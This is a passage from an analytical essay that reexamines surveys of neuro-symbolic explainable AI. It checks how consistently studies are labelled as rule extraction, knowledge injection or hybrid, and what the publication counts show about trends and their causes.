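Stan and colleagues count distillation as injection when a symbolic teacher trains a neural student. Frosst and Hinton reversed these roles, using a network to train the soft tree. This is extraction if the tree only describes the network, but if people use the tree to make predictions, it belongs with the neural decision trees, which the survey lists as hybrids.

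### One study, two categories

Unclear definitions should also produce inconsistent labels within a single survey. The article by Stan and colleagues allows a check of this because it categorizes some studies twice. Its taxonomy lists every study under one or more types of extraction, injection or hybrid, and ten later tables of applications in areas such as healthcare and finance label 34 of those studies again.

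For 17 of the 34, the label in the application table matches none of the study's labels in the taxonomy. Five examples are the studies by Padalkar, by Fischer and Vreeken, by Ghosh, by Ong and by Muyama, most of them with co-authors:

| Study | Subject | In the taxonomy | In the application tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padalkar (2024) | The image classifier NeSyFOLD | Extraction | Hybrid |
| Fischer and Vreeken (2021) | Differentiable pattern set mining | Hybrid | Extraction |
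| Ghosh (2020) | Classification rules in relaxed logical form | Hybrid | Extraction |
| Ong (2020) | Association rules for cancer biomarkers | Injection | Extraction |
| Muyama (2024) | Reinforcement learning for diagnostic pathways | Extraction | Hybrid |

NeSyFOLD could reasonably carry both labels, because its extracted rules also classify new images. The studies by Fischer and Vreeken, by Ghosh, and by Ong may fit none of the three categories. Their titles describe learning patterns or rules but don't mention a trained network that the rules explain, and without such a network no category applies. Stan and colleagues say they treat purely symbolic rule learning as "adjacent rather than central" unless it explains or constrains a deep network.

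Six of the 34 studies have more than one label in the taxonomy or an alternative such as "SKI or hybrid" in the application tables (SKI is the survey's abbreviation for injection). That leaves 28 with exactly one label in each place:

| Taxonomy label | Extraction in application tables | Injection in application tables | Hybrid in application tables | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 2 | 1 | 5 | 8 |
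| Injection | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Hybrid | 4 | 1 | 7 | 12 |
| **Total** | **7** | **6** | **15** | **28** |

The labels match for 13 studies, or 46%. Some matches would occur by luck. If someone shuffled the application labels at random, the expected share of matches would be

(8 × 7 + 8 × 6 + 12 × 15) / 28² = 36%

Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

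κ = (0.46 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36) ≈ 0.16

So the two sets of labels agree only slightly more often than shuffled labels would. But the 34 studies are chosen examples and may include more borderline cases than the other 239. The application tables may also describe studies more loosely, to illustrate a use rather than to classify a study.

The totals change less than the individual labels. Extraction goes from eight studies to seven, injection from eight to six, and hybrids from 12 to 15. Many of the moves cancel out. For example, NeSyFOLD leaves extraction and Ghosh's rules enter it. Random mistakes would therefore distort the survey's overall shares less than the decision about how to classify networks built from rules, which moves every affected study in the same direction.

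The taxonomy also puts seven studies in two of the three main categories. Relational concept bottlenecks, for example, appear under both extraction and hybrids. A fuzzy classifier for bearing faults appears under extraction and injection, although the survey's rule classifies fuzzy inference systems as hybrids. The "deep symbolic tree" by Zhuo and colleagues has all three labels, because the taxonomy lists it under extraction and injection and the application table lists it as a hybrid.

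Stan and colleagues acknowledge that the three strategies can be combined. But their published totals add up to 273, the number of studies, so each study must count once. They don't say in the article how they chose one category for each of the seven studies listed under two. Five of the seven are listed under extraction, five under hybrids and four under injection, so those choices could change a category's share by at most 1.8 percentage points.

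### Entries that look out of place

Stan and colleagues classify as injection both *MUTAN*, on "multimodal Tucker fusion" for answering questions about images, and *ReFT*, on "representation finetuning" for language models. Neither title mentions rules, logic or named concepts. This is weak evidence that the methods lack a symbolic part, since a paper can use a constraint without mentioning it in the title, but the survey doesn't describe a symbolic part for either method.

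*Pluralistic Image Completion with Gaussian Mixture Models* is more puzzling. The survey lists it as a hybrid and cites it to support the claim that provers and planners can supply proofs as explanations, but one would not expect a method for filling in missing parts of pictures to use a prover.

Barbiero and colleagues' entropy network is an easier case to judge. The survey lists it under neural decision trees, but it contains no tree and doesn't use its formula to make predictions.

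Stan and colleagues report that they first misclassified a 2021 paper by Van Looveren and Klaise as injection. The paper is about counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change to get a different output, and its method explains a model without injecting anything during training. Stan and colleagues attribute the mistake to an error in a table and say they corrected such cases in a manual audit.

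The paper now appears under rule extraction, which is a better fit but still an awkward one, because extraction is defined there as requiring a description whose predictions approximate the network's. A counterfactual such as "with a blood pressure of 135, the answer would have been low" applies to one patient and gives no prediction for the next patient.

The coding procedure helps explain why such errors could remain. Two authors tested a standard form on 30 papers and refined its definitions until they agreed. During the full review, the third author helped settle disagreements. The form covers ten topics, from the study's aims to its limitations, but has no field for the choice between extraction, injection and hybrid. The nearest field records whether the explanation is built in or post-hoc, which can separate extraction from the other two but not injection from hybrids.

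The article does not report how often the coders agreed. A kappa for the three categories would have shown whether two people applying the definitions independently assign the same category. The list of released materials includes topic assignments and selection scores for thousands of papers, but no table of the included studies and their categories. Readers have to work out each study's category from the lists in the text, which place some studies in two categories.

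Stan and colleagues warn that errors like the mismatches above are likely when a paper lies near a boundary or serves several purposes in a review, and they ask anyone repeating the work to check for them.

### Two questions that settle most cases

Two tests can replace most of these judgements. A system is a hybrid if a symbolic step runs at prediction time. Otherwise, it is injection if someone changed the deployed network to make it follow given knowledge, and extraction if no one did.

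| Does a symbolic step run at prediction time? | Did anyone change the network to follow given knowledge? | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Extraction | TREPAN |
| No | Yes | Injection | Semantic loss |
| Yes | Yes | Hybrid | Concept bottleneck trained with given rules |
| Yes | No | Hybrid | NeSyFOLD, when its rules classify images |

The first question needs a test, because otherwise people will just argue about what "symbolic step" means. One possible test is to edit the rule that the reader sees, without retraining anything, and check whether the model's answers can change. Editing TREPAN's tree has no effect on the network. Editing the rules that KBANN started from has no effect either, because the trained network no longer uses them, so KBANN counts as injection. In a crystallised Łukasiewicz network, replacing an AND with an OR means changing a neuron's bias, which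 does change the output, so that network is a hybrid.

The test would also classify the 59 disputed studies individually. A study would remain a hybrid if its logic layer's clauses can still be read and edited after training, and would move to injection if the layer only started as a set of clauses.

Knowledge graphs are another common source of disagreement. All four recommender systems in the application tables use them, and three of the four have a different label in the taxonomy. Suppose a system recommends film B and shows the path "you liked film A – same director – film B". If the system scores films by following paths through the graph, it is a hybrid, and deleting the director link can change the recommendation. If it converted the graph into numbers before training, the graph served as injected knowledge, and deleting the link changes nothing until someone recomputes those numbers.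 If a separate program finds the path after the recommendation, that is extraction.

A method's category can depend on how people use it as well as on how it works. NeSyFOLD's rules are extraction if they only describe the original image network. The distilled soft tree is also extraction while the network remains in use, but it becomes a hybrid if it replaces the network, because its tests are still neurons with learned weights. A TREPAN tree that replaces its network belongs to none of the three categories, because it is an ordinary decision tree with no neural part left to explain.

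The questions work less well for networks trained to be easy to summarise. Barbiero and colleagues' network fails the editing test, and it isn't injection either, because nobody supplied a rule for it to follow. Calling it extraction is reasonable as long as the survey also records the change to training. The same applies to Craven and Shavlik's method, which used a penalty to pull weights into clusters.

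## How has the use of the three changed over time?

Stan and colleagues describe a shift after 2020 from explaining finished networks to building models that explain themselves. Their yearly counts do show hybrids gaining ground around 2020, but from injection rather than extraction. Their survey leaves out work from before 2017, so it misses the earlier history of extraction, which flourished in the 1990s, had nearly disappeared by the 2010s, and then returned.

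### Before 2017

Extraction and injection began at almost the same time. El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first method for extracting rules from a network to 1988. The earliest injection method that Ciatto and colleagues list is from 1986, when Ballard encoded logical formulas in a network. KBANN followed in 1990. By 1996 rule extraction had its own workshop at NIPS, a leading neural network conference. In 1999 CILP extended KBANN's idea to networks that feed their outputs back into their inputs. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues credit CILP with theorems showing how such a network can carry out the reasoning of a logic program.

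Ciatto and colleagues give a year for each method, which makes it possible to count them by decade:

| Period | Extraction: reads a neural network's internals | Extraction: only queries the model | Extraction: other | Extraction, total | Injection, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1990 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 1990s | 24 | 18 | 0 | 42 | 6 |
| 2000s | 10 | 22 | 10 | 42 | 6 |
| 2010s | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 | 64 |
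| 2020 to 2023 | 23 | 7 | 5 | 35 | 40 |

The "only queries" column is somewhat inflated because it includes ordinary tree and rule learners such as C4.5, which an analyst can fit to a network's outputs but were not designed for that purpose. Three of the four methods from before 1990 are such learners.

The total number of extraction methods held steady through the 2000s and then fell sharply. El Mekkaoui and colleagues, who reviewed only methods for neural networks, put the decline earlier, after the 1990s. The two accounts are consistent because methods that use a neural network's internals had already dropped from 24 to 10 in the 2000s, while eight methods for support vector machines helped keep the total up.

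D'Avila Garcez and colleagues attribute the decline of extraction to scale, because searching through combinations of inputs became impractical as networks grew. Depth also caused problems. In one kind of deep network, researchers could extract rules from the first layer quickly and effectively, but lost accuracy in the layers above. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest that extraction may have declined because people lost interest in neural networks.

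Lost interest could explain the decline in the 2000s, but not in the 2010s, when deep learning took off yet only nine extraction methods appeared. Scale is a better explanation for that decade, although methods that only query the model, and so avoid the combinatorial search, also fell from 22 to six. Part of the gap may also arise because Ciatto and colleagues took many methods from the bibliographies of earlier surveys, which favours the decades those surveys covered.

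Injection, by contrast, grew from six methods in the 2000s to 64 in the 2010s, 57 of them from 2014 or later. About 40 of the 64 were meant for processing symbolic knowledge, for example finding missing facts in a knowledge graph. About 23 used the knowledge to help or control an ordinary predictor, compared with two in the 2000s. The number of methods relevant to explanation therefore grew by much less than the total.

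### The yearly counts since 2017

Stan and colleagues count 273 studies from January 2017 to June 2025:

| Year | Extraction | Injection | Hybrid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 2018 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| 2019 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 13 | 26 |
| 2021 | 16 | 5 | 15 | 36 |
| 2022 | 13 | 8 | 18 | 39 |
| 2023 | 13 | 19 | 25 | 57 |
| 2024 | 14 | 12 | 28 | 54 |
| 2025, to June | 8 | 11 | 16 | 35 |
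| **Total** | **79** | **71** | **123** | **273** |

The single years are too small to compare, so it helps to group them:

| Period | Extraction | Injection | Hybrid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 7 (27%) | 11 (42%) | 8 (31%) | 26 |
| 2020–2022 | 37 (37%) | 18 (18%) | 46 (46%) | 101 |
| 2023–June 2025 | 35 (24%) | 42 (29%) | 69 (47%) | 146 |

Extraction was the smallest group from 2017 to 2019, with seven of 26 studies, although Stan and colleagues see "some emphasis" on it in those years. The older survey, by Ciatto and colleagues, also lists fewer methods for extraction than for injection in the same period, with five compared to 27. Of the 27 injection methods, 17 were meant to help or control an ordinary predictor.

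Extraction then caught up. It had fewer studies than injection in 2017–2019 but twice as many in 2020–2022. Ciatto and colleagues list five extraction entries and 27 injection entries from earlier years, compared with 35 and about 40 from 2020 onward. The two surveys differ in scope and method, but neither shows researchers abandoning extraction around 2020.

The hybrid share rose by 15 percentage points at the start of the decade and has barely changed since, so the phrase "a marked turn toward hybrids" describes that period better than the years that followed. After 2022, extraction fell from 37% to 24% and injection rose from 18% to 29%.

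The result also depends on the year used to separate earlier studies from later ones. Stan and colleagues place the shift after 2020. If their table is split at the end of that year, extraction accounts for 29% of the studies in both periods, while hybrids rise from 40% to 46% and injection falls from 31% to 25%.

Nor did extraction shrink in absolute terms. Stan and colleagues say it reached a plateau, with 37 studies in 2020–2022 and 35 in 2023–2025, but the later period is six months shorter. Per year, the figures are:

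| Studies per year | Extraction | Injection | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 | 2.3 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 2020–2022 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 15.3 |
| 2023–June 2025 | 14.0 | 16.8 | 27.6 |

Extraction grew slightly and lost share because injection and hybrids grew much faster.

With only 26 early studies, the underlying hybrid share in that period could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 50%. If four more of the 26 had been hybrids, the early share would have been 46% and there would be no rise. The later fall in extraction is based on more studies. If the underlying extraction share had stayed the same, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. This evidence is still suggestive rather than conclusive, because grouping the years differently gives different results.

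The dispute over networks built from rules affects the size of the hybrid share more than its trend. Counting all 59 disputed studies as injection lowers the hybrid share, but it still rises from 19% in the early period to 24% in the middle one and stays there in the latest.

The counts stop in June 2025. If the second half of that year matched the first, extraction would reach 16 studies, equal to its 2021 peak. Work on all three approaches has continued since. In 2026 Huang and colleagues extracted programs from small transformers, Leandro published the Łukasiewicz networks, and CoExplain combined extraction with injection. These papers are too few to show how each approach's share has changed, but they do show that researchers are now applying extraction to transformers, which once seemed too complicated for it.

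### How studies got into the count

The 273 studies are what remained of a much larger pile:

| Step | Papers left |
|---|---|
| Records found in four databases | 49,836 |
| After removing duplicates | 30,117 |
| After keeping only highly ranked journals and conferences | 3,749 |
| Chosen by an algorithm as representative | 535 |
| Judged to meet the criteria | 262 |
| With 11 papers added on experts' advice | 273 |

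The search required a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent", so it would miss a paper that injects rules to improve accuracy and never mentions explanation. It probably undercounts injection and hybrids more than extraction, which is hard to describe without such words.

The ranking filter removed workshop papers, including Frosst and Hinton's 2017 paper on soft decision trees. Stan and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions were the same without the filter. Important papers are also missing for other reasons. For example, their lists of hybrids omit DeepProbLog, which appeared in 2018 at a conference that passes the filter. Adding it would raise the early hybrid share from 31% to 33%.

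The algorithm is the least familiar step. It sorted the 3,749 papers into 58 topics according to their titles, abstracts and keywords, and picked about 15% of each topic. Within a topic, it ranked papers by

score = 0.55 × diversity + 0.45 × centrality

where centrality measures how close a paper is to the middle of its topic, and diversity measures how different it is from its nearest neighbour. Both run from 0 to 1. Suppose one paper is typical of its topic (centrality 0.9) but closely resembles another paper (diversity 0.2). It scores 0.515. An unusual paper with a centrality of 0.3 and a diversity of 0.9 scores 0.63 and goes ahead of it.

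This is a sensible way to find varied examples for a review, but a poor way to estimate the share of papers that use each design. It selects fewer papers from a line of research with many similar papers than a random draw would. The algorithm therefore understates either extraction or hybrids, whichever has papers that are more alike, and the 273 studies alone are not enough to tell which that is.

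Stan and colleagues tested the selection for bias. The chosen papers had much the same spread of publication years as the rest, and were about equally close to the vocabulary of explainable, symbolic and neural AI. These checks make it less likely that the selection distorted the growth over time, but they do not cover the split between extraction, injection and hybrids. Checking that would require someone to classify a sample of the papers that the algorithm did not select.

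About half of the 535 chosen papers met the criteria. If the same were true of all 3,749, about 1,800 studies would be eligible, and the yearly table would be a sample of roughly one in seven of them. A difference as small as 37 against 35 would then mean very little.

The 11 late additions came from experts during peer review, partly to fill gaps in logic layers and concept bottlenecks, which are both hybrid categories. If all 11 were hybrids, removing them would lower the overall hybrid share from 45% to 43%. If all 11 also dated from 2020–2022, removing them would lower the hybrid share for those years from 46% to 39%. The share would then rise steadily from 31% to 39% to 47%, instead of jumping and then levelling off. This is the extreme case, but it means that the plateau after 2022 is no more certain than the rise before it.

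Two people could settle most of this by separately labelling a random sample of perhaps 300 of the 3,749 papers, which would take less work than the original review.

### Software and use in practice

Published papers measure what researchers work on, which may differ from what anyone uses. One step closer to use is whether a method comes with software that runs. Ciatto and colleagues checked this for every method they reviewed:

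| | Methods | With any software | Reusable library | Experiment code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 132 | 27 (20%) | 10 | 17 |
| Injection | 117 | 60 (51%) | 11 | 49 |

Much of this gap exists because most extraction methods date from before researchers routinely put code online. But a gap remains even among methods from 2020 onwards, with software available for about 12 of 35 extraction methods and roughly 25 of 40 injection methods.

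The two groups have nearly the same number of libraries meant for use as tools rather than for repeating an experiment, with ten against 11. At least three of the ten extraction libraries are ordinary tree or rule learners, including the decision trees in scikit-learn, a standard Python package. Programmers also later rewrote two old methods, TREPAN and KBANN, in Python.

Ciatto and colleagues have no hybrid category, so there is no matching figure for hybrids. They list DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, which both have public code, under injection.

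The surveys offer little evidence of practical use, and available code doesn't mean that an organisation relies on the method. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues mention applications in training simulators, including a 2011 system that learned rules over time to reason about people's driving skills. Stan and colleagues collect studies from healthcare, finance and other areas, but a published study on medical data doesn't show that a hospital uses the system every day. Their advice on when to choose each approach concerns what organisations should do, rather than what they already do.

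The obstacles they describe affect hybrids most. Running a symbolic solver for each prediction takes time and memory, and specialised solvers are hard to maintain and to move to another task. Some hybrids also lose a few points of accuracy on messy real-world data. Delvecchio and colleagues add that complex subjects are hard to capture in predefined rules, which they think hinders practical use of neuro-symbolic methods generally.

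The approach with the most papers does not necessarily have the most users. A bank that fits a small tree to its credit model before an audit needs only standard software and has no reason to publish anything, so a count of research papers would not include this use of extraction. The count can also miss the use of hybrids. A language model that calls a planner or a solver fits one of Kautz's hybrid patterns, and a single product of that kind could have more users than all the other systems in the survey while adding at most one study to the total. Finding out which approach has the most users would require a survey of organisations.

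### Regulation, DARPA and deep learning

Stan and colleagues link the revival of symbolic explanation to several developments. In 2016 the European Union adopted the GDPR, its data protection law, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme on explainable AI. Meanwhile, deep networks were becoming too complex to use without some way of explaining them. These causes are plausible, but the survey does not test them.

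Timing offers a partial test. The survey's own counts begin in 2017, so they can't show what happened before the events of 2016. The dates in the older survey can:

| Year | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction methods | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Injection methods | 3 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 11 | 8 | 8 | 6 |

Injection was growing well before 2016 and peaked that year, so the GDPR and DARPA's programme came too late to start its rise or have much effect on it. They are more likely to have influenced extraction, which picked up in 2020, a few years later. That delay would fit the time researchers needed to win grants, do the work and publish it, but the timing would fit anything else that happened in the late 2010s equally well.

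The content of the studies gives less support to regulation as an explanation for the change. Stan and colleagues found that only a minority of the studies made an explicit link to policy or risk controls. Researchers could still have been responding to regulation indirectly, for instance because funders wanted work on explanation.

Regulation also seems a poor explanation for a turn to hybrids. The law applies to systems that organisations already run, and Stan and colleagues themselves recommend extraction for those systems. For example, US lenders must give applicants reasons when they refuse credit. Rules extracted from a lender's existing model could help it draft those reasons, whereas a hybrid would require a new model. Legal pressure might have increased research on all three designs, but it doesn't obviously favour hybrids.

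Deep learning explains more of the pattern. Ciatto and colleagues argue that when enthusiasm for networks rises, so does interest in making them understandable, which fits both the 1990s and the 2020s. They also point out that a network's structure and training are unusually easy to modify. That is a reason for injection and hybrids to grow along with deep learning, while the old combinatorial extraction methods struggled with larger networks. But deep learning doesn't explain why extraction didn't recover until 2020, when deep networks had been prominent for most of a decade.

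Some of the change came from within the field. D'Avila Garcez and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers were moving away from carrying out logical reasoning inside a network, and that some now preferred looser systems in which separate neural and symbolic parts communicate. The number of hybrids counted by Stan and colleagues jumped the next year, which may reflect work that was already under way.

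The total rose from nine studies in 2019 to 57 in 2023. Part of this rise may reflect the growth of AI research as a whole, since researchers published far more AI papers of every kind in 2023 than in 2017. Showing that symbolic explanation attracted a growing share of attention would require dividing each year's count by the number of AI papers in the same journals and conferences.
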